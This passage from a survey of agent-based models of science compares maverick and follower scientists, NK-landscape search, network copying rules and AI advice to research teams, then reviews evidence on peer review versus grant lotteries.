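Pöyhönen changed a different set of assumptions. In the original model, the community gets credit only for the first visit to a patch, which implies that one visit uncovers everything an approach has to offer. In Pöyhönen's "broadcasting model", scientists use up a patch gradually. In most of the analysis, each round of work extracts 1% of the remaining value. One scientist working on a patch worth 1,000 collects 10 units in the first round and 9.9 in the second, and has collected about half the total after 69 rounds. The community's score is the total value its members have extracted.

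Scientists in this model can also see everyone's current position and success, as if through publications and conferences, but they have to walk to a colleague's patch one step at a time. A scientist sets out for it if

(colleague's value − own value) / distance > α,

where α is her threshold for social learning. For example, if her patch is worth 100 and a colleague 20 steps away is on one worth 600, moving there promises 25 units per step. A scientist with a threshold of 1 goes, and one with a threshold of 100 stays and looks for higher ground nearby. Pöyhönen calls the first kind social learners and the second individual learners.

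On two smooth hills, 50 individual learners did slightly better than 50 social learners. The individual learners spread over both hills, while the social learners all rushed to the first hill anyone found, used it up, and then had to look for the other.

Pöyhönen then added small bumps to the landscape. A bump represents an approach that is not very good but that no small change would improve. Individual learners got stuck on these bumps. Social learners did much better because they would cross worse ground to reach a successful colleague, but they crowded onto one hill and often never found the second. Replacing ten of the 50 social learners with individual learners helped, because at least one individual learner was usually working on the neglected hill. When the first hill ran low, after about 500 rounds, the others could see where to go next.

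The best communities had 10 to 20% individual learners. With more, too many scientists got stuck on bumps. The best share depends on the landscape and on how quickly patches run out. If each round extracts at least 10% of a patch's remaining value, individual learners can do better than social learners even on a bumpy landscape. If there are too many bumps, no community makes much progress.

Pöyhönen also tested the argument about costs, using a version of the original model in which every scientist had to wait ten cycles on entering an unvisited patch. An even mixture of mavericks and followers then reached high ground faster than mavericks alone, which gives Weisberg and Muldoon's conclusion some of the support it had lacked. However, Pöyhönen measured success by the average height of the patches scientists occupied. This measure favors followers, because a community with everyone on the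 same peak would get the highest possible score.

On smooth landscapes, mixing types of scientist helps in Thoma's rebuilt model but makes almost no difference in Pöyhönen's. One possible reason is that Thoma's scientists can jump to a distant patch, while Pöyhönen's must move there step by step. The types also differ, since Thoma's explorers deliberately avoid other people's work, whereas Pöyhönen's individual learners pay little attention to it. Until someone changes these features one at a time, the difference in results does not count as evidence against either model's result.

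### What landscape models are for

Nobody knows the shape of the landscape in a real field, which Alexander and colleagues regard as a fundamental problem. Weisberg and Muldoon wrote that anyone who wants to find the most significant truths quickly should employ mavericks, but this advice is good only where the landscape suits mavericks. On NK landscapes, where the value of each choice depends on other choices, Alexander and colleagues found that even learning from others often brought no benefit. They doubt that this kind of simulation can ever establish that cognitive diversity helps science.

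The advice also depends on how accurate scientists are. Suppose the first scientist to try a valuable approach mistakenly reports that it is worthless. Mavericks avoid approaches that others have tried, so, as Alexander and colleagues point out, they could miss that peak for a very long time. A follower would not be drawn to it either, but a control might walk across it and discover the error. Such errors cannot occur in the original model because its scientists never make mistakes.

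The usual response to such worries is to check a result under many different assumptions. Aydinonat, Reijula and Ylikoski (2020), in *Argumentative Landscapes*, propose that philosophers treat the models as contributions to an argument and judge them as a family. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto also favor studying the whole family, but they add that this is not enough if all the models share unrealistic assumptions, and that at least some of the rules must credibly describe how scientists behave.

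Pesonen (2024), in *Highly idealized models of scientific inquiry as conceptual systems*, defends the models as aids to reasoning. People have trouble imagining how thousands of scientists affect one another, and their intuitions about it vary with their training. A simple model, like an analogy, can give them a common picture to reason with even if it is inaccurate. Someone who has seen simulated scientists get stuck on a low hill can recognize a similar possibility in a real field without running the program. On this view, simplification is an advantage because it makes the idea easier to grasp, pass on and criticize.

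Pesonen also warns that a memorable picture can give people a false sense of understanding when all they have learned is how the model behaves. The landscape came from evolutionary biology, where height stands for the fitness of an organism's genes, and it is unclear what its two horizontal dimensions represent in science. Recommending a change to a real research community requires predicting what the change would do, and Pesonen thinks most current models are suitable only for exploring theories.

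Pesonen therefore concedes much of what the skeptics wanted. Alexander and colleagues object to drawing conclusions about real science from an invented landscape, and Pesonen does not claim that such a landscape can show what share of scientists should be mavericks. Using the models heuristically, as a source of ideas, is easier to justify, provided that people then check those ideas. Pöyhönen's bumps, for instance, raise the question of how often researchers in a given field have had to accept worse results for a while before a new approach led to better ones. Historians or the researchers themselves could try to answer that question, but rerunning the simulation would not settle it.

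## Organizational learning and search on rugged landscapes

The simulated scientists in Pöyhönen's model got stuck on low peaks because no small change would improve their approach. Researchers who study companies had been modeling this problem since the 1990s. They had also modeled how an organization can lose good ideas by teaching its members too well.

### Fast and slow learners

March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, simulated an organization of 50 people and its "code", meaning the beliefs and procedures it teaches them. Reality consists of 30 facts, each with a value of 1 or −1. For each fact, a member believes the value is 1, believes it is −1, or has no opinion. The members start with random beliefs and the code starts with none.

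In each period, each of a member's beliefs that differs from the code changes to match it with probability p₁. The code also changes to match the members whose beliefs are right about more facts than it is. If the number of these members who differ from the code on a fact exceeds the number who match it by k, the code changes on that fact with probability 1 − (1 − p₂)^k. For example, if p₂ is 0.5 and four of these members differ from the code while one matches it, k is 3 and the code changes with probability 0.875.

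Nobody in the model observes reality, so the organization can only come to know what some member happened to believe at the start. Learning stops once everyone agrees with the code, whether or not the code is right.

March ran the simulation 80 times at each setting. Organizational knowledge ended up highest, by a wide margin, when the code changed quickly and members learned slowly. The code can improve only by drawing on members who disagree with it. When members learn slowly (p₁ = 0.1), one who is right where the code is wrong has a 73% chance of still disagreeing after three periods, compared with 0.1% when they learn quickly (p₁ = 0.9).

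Mixing fast and slow learners also helped. Most of the gain came from the slow learners but went to the fast ones, because they picked up each improvement in the code sooner. Slow learners therefore resemble Thoma's explorers, who help the community more than themselves.

New recruits are another source of variety. When members learn the code quickly, moderate turnover improves the organization's knowledge. A recruit knows less on average than the person she replaces, but more of what she knows is new to the code. When members learn slowly, the organization already has enough variety, and turnover lowers members' average knowledge. *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited*, which adds features of real organizations to the simulation, also finds that a little turnover offsets the harm from fast learning.

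The model assumes that an organization can tell which members' beliefs are more accurate overall than its code, even though it cannot tell which of those beliefs are true. A company might identify these members from their past forecasts. In a research field with no such record, the code could just as easily come to reflect the beliefs of people who are merely confident.

### A landscape with three choices

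In March's model, being right about one of the 30 facts does not change the value of being right about another. But the value of one choice in a research approach often depends on the others. An NK landscape, which biologists devised to study how genes work together, represents this dependence. An approach consists of N yes-or-no choices. Each choice contributes a number between 0 and 1 that depends on that choice and K others, and the value of the approach is the average of these contributions.

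Suppose a laboratory uses an instrument, samples and a statistical method, and can choose an old or new version of each. The instrument's contribution depends on the samples, the samples' contribution on the method, and the method's contribution on the instrument, so N is 3 and K is 1. Simulations usually draw the contributions at random, but this example uses simple ones. An item contributes 0.6 if it and the item it depends on are both old, 0.9 if both are new, and 0.3 if they differ.

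| Number of new items | Average contribution | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.6 + 0.6 + 0.6)/3 | 0.6 |
| 1 | (0.3 + 0.3 + 0.6)/3 | 0.4 |
| 2 | (0.9 + 0.3 + 0.3)/3 | 0.5 |
| 3 | (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9)/3 | 0.9 |

A laboratory with three old items is on a local peak. Any single change lowers its value from 0.6 to 0.4, so if it makes one change at a time and keeps only improvements, it will never reach 0.9. If K were 0, each item would have a better version regardless of the others, and the laboratory could reach the highest value by improving them one by one.

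At the other extreme, K is N − 1 and changing one choice changes every contribution, so the values of neighboring approaches are unrelated. An approach is a peak if it is better than all N of its neighbors, which has a probability of 1/(N + 1). With 20 choices, about 50,000 of the 1,048,576 possible approaches are peaks.

Daniel Levinthal used NK landscapes in 1997 to study how companies adapt. Companies that improve by small steps tend to settle on a peak near their starting point, so they can remain different from one another long after their founding, even if they all face the same market. Small steps also achieve less as K rises.

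### Fast and slow networks

People can escape a local peak by copying someone on a higher one, but copying can also draw them away from an approach that was about to improve. *The Parable of the Hare and the Tortoise*, a working-paper version of a study Lazer and Friedman published in 2007, found that on complex problems, networks that spread information quickly find better solutions at first but end up with worse ones than slow networks.

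Their simulation has 100 people on a moderately rugged landscape with 20 choices. When people compare approaches, each copies her most successful neighbor if that neighbor is doing better than she is. Otherwise she tries one random change to her own approach and keeps it if it helps. Information spreads fastest when everyone is linked to everyone else, and slowest when people are linked in a line, where two people are about 34 links apart on average.

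The three-choice example shows why delay in sharing results can help. One laboratory has three old items, worth 0.6. Another has new samples and a new method but an old instrument, worth 0.5. If the second laboratory immediately sees the first one's result, it copies the first laboratory's choices, and both stay at 0.6 forever. If the second laboratory works alone, it has a one-in-three chance in each round of trying the new instrument and reaching 0.9. It has an 87% chance of doing so within five rounds. The first laboratory can then copy it, but only if the two are eventually in contact.

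This resembles the Zollman effect, but the loss comes from abandoning an approach before finding out how good it could become, rather than from unlucky data. Everyone sees the true value of every approach they compare.

In *Problem Complexity in Parallel Problem Solving*, Herrmann, Grahl and Rothlauf (2014) reran the simulation with every value of K from 0 to 19, using 100 landscapes for each value and 100 runs per landscape. They counted how often at least one person found the best approach, whereas Lazer and Friedman had averaged everyone's scores. The line eventually did better than the complete network at intermediate values of K, but the difference shrank toward zero on easier and harder landscapes. People find the top of an easy landscape however they communicate. On a very hard one, knowing a good approach helps little in finding a better one, so copying it hardly helps. The same pattern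 appeared when the simulated people looked for the shortest route through up to 20 cities, which suggests it does not depend on the NK landscape.

### Whom to copy

Barkoczi and Galesic (2016), in *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, showed that which network performs better also depends on whom people copy. They simulated 100 people on landscapes with 15 choices and a K of 7, and compared a complete network with nine networks in which each person had 19 neighbors. In every round, a person looked at the approaches of three or nine neighbors and picked either the most successful or the most common one. She adopted it if it was better than her own, and otherwise tried a single change to her own approach.

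Slow networks achieved better final results when people copied their most successful neighbor, as Lazer and Friedman had found, but fast networks did better when people copied the most common approach. Copying the most common approach among three neighbors led to the best long-run results on every rugged landscape, while copying the most successful neighbor was quickest when there was only one peak.

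Conformists explore more because 100 people who start at random among 32,768 approaches almost never share one. A conformist who sees three different approaches has no majority to follow, so she works on her own. She starts copying only after several people have arrived at the same approach, by which time they have probably improved it. Conformity therefore delays copying, as a slow network would, and a fast network then spreads the results. Combining a slow network with a slow copying rule can keep good approaches from spreading.

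Wu (2023), in *Those Who Know Better*, obtained a similar delay with a simpler rule. In one community of 100 people, everyone periodically copied their best neighbor. In another, everyone copied a random neighbor who was doing better than they were. With 20 choices, the second community improved more slowly but generally ended up higher, and adding links harmed it much less. Its members gave up some immediate improvement but never had to switch to a worse approach, so the rule is easier to recommend than stubbornness.

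The advantage was less reliable when people copied each other in every round. Suppose some people are near a fairly high peak and others are near a higher one. If the first group reaches its peak sooner, everyone may copy it before the second group has finished climbing. Copying any better neighbor lets both groups keep climbing only if people also have time to search on their own between rounds of copying.

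In a mixed community, people who copied the best performer did better early on than those who copied anyone doing better than themselves, and everyone eventually reached the same approach. Each person therefore has a reason to copy the best performer and leave the slower rule to others. Wu found a similar conflict on NK landscapes, where scientists gain by withholding their results, as companies do in the network models.

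### Group size and partly separate teams

A sparse network slows the spread of good approaches as well as bad ones, and this does more harm in a large community. Jonard, Reijula and Marengo (2024) studied the effect in *Group problem solving*, using a bandit problem in which one option succeeded 50% of the time and the other 49%. They varied the number of people and the share of possible links that were present separately.

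After 2,000 rounds, fewer links consistently helped only groups of up to eight people. Groups of 12 or more did best with about 35% of all possible links. After 10,000 rounds, these larger groups did best with closer to 20%, because good results had more time to spread. In this model, a shorter deadline therefore favors more communication.

Networks with similar average accuracy can also differ in risk. With 48 people, a very sparse network and one with 78% of possible links both led about 80% of people, on average, to choose the better option after 2,000 rounds. In the sparse network, most people were right in nearly every run, while in the dense one everyone was right in about three-quarters of runs and everyone was wrong in about a quarter.

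Jonard and colleagues then divided 96 people into tightly linked teams and redirected some links at random, usually to people on other teams. Teams of 12 to 24 did best, with about a tenth of the links redirected. The first few links between teams helped the most. Christina Fang and colleagues had found a similar benefit in 2010 with a variation of March's model, so the result does not depend on one learning rule. This suggests letting the members of each research group work closely together while keeping some contact between groups.

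### Copying part of an approach

In the NK models above, people copy whole approaches, but Alexander and colleagues had them share single changes. Whenever a change improved one person's approach, everyone else made the same change without checking whether it suited their own.

With random contributions, sharing made almost no difference. On landscapes with 96 choices and a K of 8, the average value after 1,000 rounds was 0.68 without sharing and 0.70 with it. The three-choice example shows why sharing helped so little. A laboratory that already has a new instrument and new samples goes from 0.5 to 0.9 by adopting the new method, but a laboratory with three old items that copies this change falls from 0.6 to 0.4.

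Alexander and colleagues then made the landscape more regular, so that a choice contributed more the more neighboring choices had the same setting. On this landscape, sharing cut the average number of steps from 994 to 508 when K was 2, and from 995 to 253 when K was 8. They concluded that social learning helps only on landscapes that suit it.

Their comparison is weaker than it looks, because they reported final values for the random landscapes but emphasized speed for the regular ones. When K is 0, the peak's value averages 2/3, since each choice contributes the better of two random numbers. People reached about that value with or without sharing, so sharing could only have helped them reach it sooner, and final values do not measure speed. Even on the regular landscapes, final values rose only slightly with sharing, from 0.90 to 0.93 when K was 8. The tests support the narrower conclusion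 that copying isolated changes rarely leads people to higher peaks on random landscapes.

### Advice from AI systems

An AI system that gives every laboratory the same advice can encourage this kind of copying. *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin 2026) simulates 100 research teams that each make 20 choices. The AI system can advise on ten of these, such as how to analyze data, but not on the other ten, such as how to work with patients. In most of the reported runs, each team has the expertise to change ten randomly selected choices without help.

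In each round, a team may compare itself with its neighbors and copy the best one. If it doesn't, it either tries a change of its own or asks the AI system. The uniform version of the system recommends the ten computational choices of the team currently doing best. A team can see immediately whether the advice would help and reject it if not, but asking takes up the round.

Uniform advice helped when the problem split cleanly into the part the system handled and the part it didn't. Fazelpour and colleagues measured how cleanly it split by the share of dependencies that stay within one part, counting each choice's dependence on itself. When the share was at least 80%, low to moderate use of the system improved the final results. At 70% or less, the advice helped little at best, and heavy use did harm. On average, it reduced the diversity of the teams' approaches by 25%.

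Some of that loss came from teams settling on the leader's choices too soon. But on problems that could not be cleanly divided into separate parts, much of it came from teams asking for advice that they then rejected because it did not fit their other choices, which left fewer rounds for their own experiments. This hurt more capable teams more. Teams that could change only 5 of the 20 choices themselves kept small gains, while those that could change 15 often made early gains that later turned into losses.

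Fazelpour and colleagues also tested two variations of the advice. Recommending the choices of a random team from the top tenth helped only on problems that split cleanly into separate parts. Personalized advice, which named the single computational change that would most improve the team's own approach, helped on a much wider range of problems. At low rates of use, it preserved or slightly increased diversity. It helped even more when teams focused their own experiments on choices the system could not advise on.

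The comparison favors personalized advice because that system has access to the exact value of changes nobody has tried, while the uniform system can only recommend what a team is already doing. To separate this advantage from the benefit of fitting advice to each team, Fazelpour and colleagues tested a system that picked from teams' existing computational choices according to how well each would suit the team asking. This also did better than uniform advice, so the fit matters, but the system still had to predict perfectly how untested combinations would perform. Adding some errors to the single-change system made it only slightly worse. A real system would also need an accurate description of each team's approach, including practices that researchers rarely write down.

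### Misleading signs of success

In every NK simulation described so far, people can see how good an approach is. *Nothing Deceives Like Success* (Louis and Dubova, 2026) removes this assumption. Its simulated scientists run experiments and build theories, which are small neural networks that learn patterns in the results. The scientists judge a theory by how well it fits the data they have collected, while the simulation separately measures how well the theory predicts the part of the world it is meant to explain.

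Louis and Dubova ran 2,301 simulations with 20 to 200 scientists and randomly drawn settings. The scientists generally overestimated their theories, even when they did not learn from each other, and did so more when the world had more variables. Louis and Dubova also varied how strongly scientists preferred to copy parts of theories that appeared successful. The table shows how the strength of that preference correlated with the results.

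| Quality of theories | Correlation with a stronger preference for apparent success |
|---|---|
| Average, as it appeared to the scientists | 0.17 |
| Average, actual | −0.05 |
| Worst quarter, actual | 0.36 |
| Best quarter, actual | −0.57 |

Copying apparent success replaced many of the worst theories but made the best ones worse, leaving the average almost unchanged. This could be a good trade-off in a field that mainly aims to avoid serious mistakes, but it is a poor one where progress depends on a single excellent theory.

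Louis and Dubova next used an optimization program to find the settings that made theories look most successful. These were a strong preference for copying success and the most flexible theories available. Compared with communities given random settings, the resulting communities ranked at the 81st percentile for apparent success but only the 32nd for actual success. Flexibility contributed to this gap as well as copying, since flexible theories can fit accidental patterns in the data even when no one copies them.

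The scientists in this model are unusually easy to mislead because they judge a theory on the same data they used to build it. Real scientists can test theories on new data or ask another laboratory to repeat an experiment. But copying success may still do some harm when scientists judge theories better. Even in communities that were good at recognizing the best theories, a strong preference for copying success left the best quarter with a median error of 87.5, compared with 67.7 in communities without that preference.

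## Peer review and funding lotteries in models and trials

In most of the models discussed so far, scientists can work on any approach they like. Most academic scientists need a grant first, and funders usually award grants by peer review, in which other scientists judge written proposals. Avin's *Centralised Funding and Epistemic Exploration* adds grant funding to the epistemic landscape model and compares peer review with a lottery.

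### Reviewers who see part of the landscape

Avin's landscape has many hills of random height and width. Each scientist holds a grant of two to seven years for the project at one point. When the grant ends, she adds the value of that point to the community's total. She then moves to the highest neighboring point and applies again, competing with newcomers who start at random points. About one applicant in five succeeds. Repeating a finished project has no value. In some runs, a major discovery also lowers the value of similar projects and raises a new hill somewhere else.

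In Avin's model, reviewers know the exact value of every project within two steps of past or present work, and nothing about the rest. Under peer review, the funder supports only the most valuable projects that reviewers can see. Under a lottery, it chooses projects at random, regardless of value. A mixed rule, which Avin calls triage, awards half the grants by ranking and half by lottery among projects that reviewers cannot see. For comparison, Avin simulated an ideal funder that knows the whole landscape.

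After 50 simulated years, the lottery and the mixed rule had produced more than peer review on landscapes of 100 by 100 points or larger. *Centralised Funding and the Division of Cognitive Labour*, which presents an earlier version of the model, reports a slight advantage for selection based on past results on small landscapes, where reviewers can see almost everything. On a landscape of 150 by 150 points, the lottery beat peer review when reviewers could see two or three steps, and the mixed rule still beat it when they could see four or five.

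The ideal funder did best when only finished projects lost value. When major discoveries also changed the value of other projects, it did about as well on large landscapes as the lottery and the mixed rule. This is probably because it concentrates its grants in the area that is currently most valuable, and the first major discovery there lowers that area's value.

Two of Avin's assumptions about reviewers bias the model in opposite directions. Simulated reviewers never fund anything outside their range, whereas real ones mark down very novel proposals but sometimes accept them, so the model exaggerates the harm peer review does to exploration. But simulated reviewers also make no mistakes about familiar work, which makes peer review look better than it is.

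A third assumption, which matters more for policy, is that newcomers appear evenly across the landscape, so a lottery spreads grants evenly too. Real applicants may cluster around the leading plan. If 90% of proposals build on that plan, they will receive 90% of the grants on average under a lottery. A lottery stops reviewers from filtering out unproven directions, but it can only fund the ones that applicants propose.

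### The cost of competing for grants

Peer review also takes time that applicants could have spent on research. In *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions*, Gross and Bergstrom (2018) cite a survey that found faculty at leading American universities spent 19% of their available research time preparing proposals. Their model treats a grant program as a contest in which applicants put work into proposals whether or not they win.

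Let v be the scientific value of a project, and p the share of applicants who receive a grant. A stronger proposal costs more research time, but a good idea is easier to write up well, so in their main example the cost of a proposal of given strength is proportional to 1/v. Suppose that reviewers judge perfectly and that applicants care only about the science. Let v* be the value of the least valuable project that gets funded. Competition forces its author to spend effort worth v*, everything she stands to gain. The other winners only have to match her proposal, which costs someone with a project of value v

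v* × (v*/v).

The net gain from a grant is v minus this cost. In the example, values run from 0.25 to 1 and low values are the most common, so v* equals 1 − 0.75√p. This gives a v* of 0.50 if 45% of applicants win and 0.71 if 15% win. The table gives averages per grant. In the last column, winning also brings prestige or promotion worth 0.25 to the applicant and nothing to science.

| Rule | Value of funded project | Research lost to writing | Net gain | Net gain when winning brings prestige |
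|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fund the top 45% | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Fund the top 15% | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.18 | −0.04 |
| Draw 15% by lot from the top 45% | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.09 |

In Gross and Bergstrom's model, funding fewer people raises the quality of the winning projects, but it raises the effort wasted on proposals faster. When winning also brings prestige, a program that funds the top 15% does science more harm than good. A partial lottery avoids this because a place in the draw is worth only a third of a grant, so each entrant spends a third as much effort on getting it. Gross and Bergstrom prove that the net gain per grant depends only on how many people qualify for the draw, not on how many win, even when reviewers make mistakes. In an ordinary contest, mistakes reduce the waste when grants are scarce, because applicants gain less from polishing a proposal that reviewers cannot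 tell from its rivals.

Gross and Bergstrom did not estimate these values from data, and the example favors lotteries more than it first appears to. The average project is worth 0.5, so awarding grants at random without proposals would yield a net gain of 0.5, better than any row of the table. This result assumes that even the worst project is worth 0.25, but a real lottery without a quality check would attract people with worthless projects. The model therefore gives a reason to make competition for the last few places less fine-grained, but it does not show how many applicants should qualify.

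Some evidence suggests that competition, more than paperwork, determines how much effort researchers spend on grant applications. In 2014, Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council halved the length of its applications, but researchers spent more time on them.

### Why scientists propose and choose safe work

Even if proposals took no time to write, judging work in advance would discourage some risky projects. In *Why ex post peer review encourages high-risk research* (2021), Gross and Bergstrom imagine an experiment that would settle whether there is life on Mars. Seventy percent of scientists are sure there is none, and the other 30% are sure there is. Scientists who turn out to be wrong value the result at 1, and the others learn nothing from it.

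A scientist who believes in Martian life expects her published result to change the minds of 70% of her colleagues, so to her the experiment is worth 0.7. Before she can do it, she has to persuade reviewers, each of whom expects the result to confirm what he or she already believes. If they count only what they would learn themselves, the proposal is worth 0 to all of them. If they count what their colleagues would learn, its average worth is

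(0.7 × 0.3) + (0.3 × 0.7) = 0.42.

A scientist gets credit for having been right when others were wrong only after the work is done, and her confidence doesn't count beforehand. A funder could recover part of the loss with little effort by telling reviewers to consider what the field would learn. A partial lottery helps only if the proposal passes the first round of review, where reviewers may apply the same reasoning.

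Judging finished work also favors safe projects. Gross and Bergstrom (2024), in *Rationalizing risk aversion in science*, attribute this bias to hidden effort. When a project produces nothing, colleagues cannot tell whether the scientist took a risk or did very little work. In their example, a project of risk r fails with probability r even if the scientist works as hard as she can, and is worth r on average if it succeeds. Its expected value is r(1 − r), which is highest, at 0.25, when r is one half.

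If colleagues could see how hard everyone worked, they would reward all hard workers equally, and everyone could choose projects with the best level of risk. Since they cannot, they have to reward success more than failure to keep people working, which discourages risky projects. Larger rewards for major discoveries would restore the incentive to take risks but would make scientists' livelihoods less secure. The scientific community sets its own rewards and compromises between encouraging risk and protecting livelihoods. As a result, its members choose safer projects and work a little less, and average output falls to 0.203, or 19% below the maximum.

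The model covers a single project, whereas a scientist with several can balance risky ones against safe ones. Still, the problem would remain if funders changed how they award grants, because a scientist who wins a funding lottery and then fails has just as little to show her next employer.

*Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models a field in which AI systems have made papers easy to produce. Authors choose between exploratory work and work designed to win acceptance, while reviewers choose between careful checking and quick judgments from surface signs. If y is the share of quick reviews, the advantage of acceptance-seeking work is α + βy. If α = −1 and β = 2, exploratory work has the advantage only when fewer than half of reviews are quick. Reviewers also have a threshold for switching to quick judgments, because acceptance-seeking work increases the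 number of papers they must read.

The field moves toward exploration and careful review when the shares of safe work and quick review are both below their thresholds, and toward safe work and quick review when both are above. Once most work is safe and most review is quick, no author or reviewer gains by changing alone. Temporary payments for careful reviewing could have a permanent effect if they lasted long enough to move the field across the boundary. No one has yet measured which side of the boundary any real field is on.

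### How well review scores predict results

A lottery among the better proposals loses little if reviewers can't tell which of them will succeed, and several studies suggest that they mostly can't. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) summarizes a study of 6,873 grants from the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. When one grant led to a paper among the most cited 10% and another did not, reviewers had ranked the more successful grant higher 52% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. But another study found a moderate correlation between scores and citations among 227 funded projects.

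These studies are limited because they cover only projects that won funding. If reviewers had already removed the worst proposals, their scores could look useless among the funded projects even though the review was valuable.

Wang avoided the problem by studying papers that a leading machine-learning conference had rejected between 2017 and 2024, many of which later appeared elsewhere. If the conference had accepted 10% more papers each year, choosing the rejected papers with the highest average scores would have yielded papers that ranked, on average, 6.6 percentile points higher in later citations than papers drawn at random from the rejected pool. With 1% more places, the advantage would have been 10.7 points.

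So scores do carry information, but this test favors them. The reviewers judged finished papers, which are easier to assess than plans. Funders also hold draws among proposals that have passed a quality check, not among all those they would otherwise reject. Wang could trace citations for only about 70% of the eligible papers, and average citations are a poor measure of rare breakthroughs.

Wang mainly examined the "golden ticket", which lets one enthusiastic reviewer fund a proposal that the rest of the panel would reject. Denmark's Villum Foundation has used such a vote since 2017. Picking papers with one unusually keen reviewer, after adjusting for the papers' average scores, did no better than a lottery. This is evidence against the idea that a lone supporter's score identifies neglected work, though a reviewer with only one ticket might take more care in using it than in giving a score.

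Reviewers' judgments are least reliable near the funding cutoff. Wang cites an Australian estimate that 59% of 620 funded grants would sometimes have been rejected by a different set of reviewers. When extra federal money let the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute fund 165 projects below its usual cutoff, their citation impact per dollar did not differ clearly from that of 458 projects above it.

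Reviewers also seem to penalize risk. In *Peer review*, Gallo and Schmaling (2022) report an experiment with mock evaluations in which a proposal's risks predicted reviewers' scores more strongly than its strengths did. An abstract that Marginal Revolution reprinted in 2025 describes a study of more than 100,000 grants from the US National Institutes of Health, and it found that the agency renewed risky projects at markedly lower rates. Two of the study's four measures of risk, extreme results and disruptiveness, depend on how the work turned out, so they partly reflect luck as well as boldness. The other two, changing direction and standing apart from one's field, are closer to measures of exploration, and by these measures too the agency renewed risky projects less often.

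### Lotteries in practice

Since 2013, New Zealand's Health Research Council has awarded its Explorer Grants, which support novel ideas, by a draw among proposals that reviewers judge to qualify. Barnett, Blakely and colleagues (2024) used the draw as a natural experiment in *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*, comparing the output of winners and losers among 88 researchers followed for an average of 3.8 years. This comparison measures the effect of a grant on a researcher, but it cannot show whether the lottery chose better projects than reviewers would have, because both groups came from the same draw. With 88 people, the study could also detect only a large difference.

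Avin (2018) reports in *Mavericks and Lotteries* that the Volkswagen Foundation added a lottery to its Experiment! program in 2017 to encourage novel ideas. The Swiss National Science Foundation uses chance more narrowly, to break ties, according to SmartyGrants' *Grantmaking in the AI age*. Breaking ties by lottery is easy to defend because reviewers have no preference between the tied proposals, but it doesn't help unconventional proposals that never come close to winning.

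The Austrian Science Fund has run a lottery for high-risk research since 2019. The Research on Research Institute's *Funding high-risk research* describes three stages: the fund's board screens anonymous proposals for risk and plausibility, an international jury decides which are fundable, and a draw picks the winners. The fund tells applicants in advance that it accepts failure, which partly addresses the problem of hidden effort, at least with respect to this funder's opinion of the scientist.

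Since 2022 the British Academy, which funds the humanities and social sciences, has awarded small grants of up to two years by lottery among applications that pass a quality check. *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) gives figures for the first three years. Applications rose from about 600 a round to more than 1,100. The share of applications from researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage rose from 13% to 19%, and their share of awards from 11% to 17%. The share of awards to Black or Black British researchers rose from 2% to 3%.

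Other things could have changed over those years, so Thomas, Barnett and Emond (*Did the switch to using partial randomisation…*, 2025) compared the scheme with two Academy fellowships. They attribute about 500 extra applicants a year to the switch. This is the most relevant result for exploration, because a lottery can fund only what people propose. But new applicants do not necessarily bring new approaches. The Academy's chief executive told Times Higher Education (*Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars*, 2025) that ideas that "go against the stream" had become more likely to win. Testing that impression would require comparing the content of proposals before and after the change.

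The rise in applications also complicates the argument based on saved effort. With 1,100 applicants instead of 600, total writing time falls only if each application takes less than about 55% as long as before.

A scheme at Germany's Foundation for Innovation in Higher Education held the draw before peer review. Times Higher Education's *Adding lottery to funding process 'improves women's success rates'* (2025) reports that this can raise women's chance of success by almost a quarter. Gross and Bergstrom's formulas suggest that an early draw can also reduce reviewers' work without changing the average value or waste. For example, a funder could draw a third of applicants at random, ask only those for full proposals and fund the top 45% of them. It would then give grants to 15% of applicants, and reviewers would read only a third as many proposals as they would with a draw after review.

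None of these results shows whether lotteries lead to more discoveries. The British Academy extended its trial to 2028 partly because three years was too short to learn about research outcomes, and CoARA's *Assessment lotteries* describes the effects of lotteries as largely unknown. A direct test would take one pool of qualified proposals, fund some by rank and others by lot, and compare the results years later. *Where next for partial randomisation of research funding?* (Stafford, Rombach and Hind, 2023) considers whether such trials are feasible. One obstacle is the number of grants needed. By the standard formula, an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 5 percentile points, which Wang treats as small, requires about 430 grants in each group. The same chance of detecting a rise in breakthroughs from 1% of grants to 2% requires about 2,300 in each group.

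Funders could use the lotteries they already run to measure how much information they lose by ignoring reviewers' scores. If reviewers score the qualifying proposals and the funder draws winners without using the scores, the winners will include people from the whole qualifying range, and the funder can compare their scores with their later results.

### Objections to lotteries

The main objection to lotteries is that they give up the information reviewers provide. Nintil's *Fund people, not projects IV* argues that peer review predicts impact substantially better than chance, especially for the most influential papers, though far from perfectly. If so, a lottery loses the most information about the proposals likely to have the most impact. Funders can limit the loss by selecting the clearly outstanding proposals by rank and drawing lots only among the next group, or by giving better proposals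 better odds. In Gross and Bergstrom's contest model, a lottery with several tiers of odds falls between a ranking and a simple draw in both the value of the projects and the effort applicants waste. Neither remedy helps proposals that reviewers dislike because they are unfamiliar. Avin's mixed rule suits these better because it sets money aside for work that reviewers are poorly placed to judge.

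Critics also worry that lotteries will lead applicants to prepare less carefully. In the contest model, the lottery is meant to reduce the effort spent on proposals. The model allows for some benefit from writing them by assuming that applicants recover a third of their effort as clearer ideas, but it treats the value of each project as fixed. If planning turns mediocre projects into good ones, weaker competition could lower the quality of the research. The British Academy's experience is mildly reassuring, since around 60% of applicants passed the quality check in each round even as the pool grew. This evidence would be weaker if assessors had relaxed their standards.

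Legitimacy may be the hardest problem for a public funder, which has to explain its choices to taxpayers and to the people it turned down. One reader of *Times Higher Education* called the British Academy's scheme a mockery of applicants' hard work. Wang cites a survey in which scientists rejected pure randomization but accepted it after peer review had screened the applications, and another in which applicants to New Zealand's scheme favored it by about two to one. People who apply to a lottery are more likely than others to approve of one, so the first survey is the better guide. The Academy's chief executive reported, citing anecdotes, that early-career applicants found it easier to tell their universities that they had passed the quality test and lost the draw.

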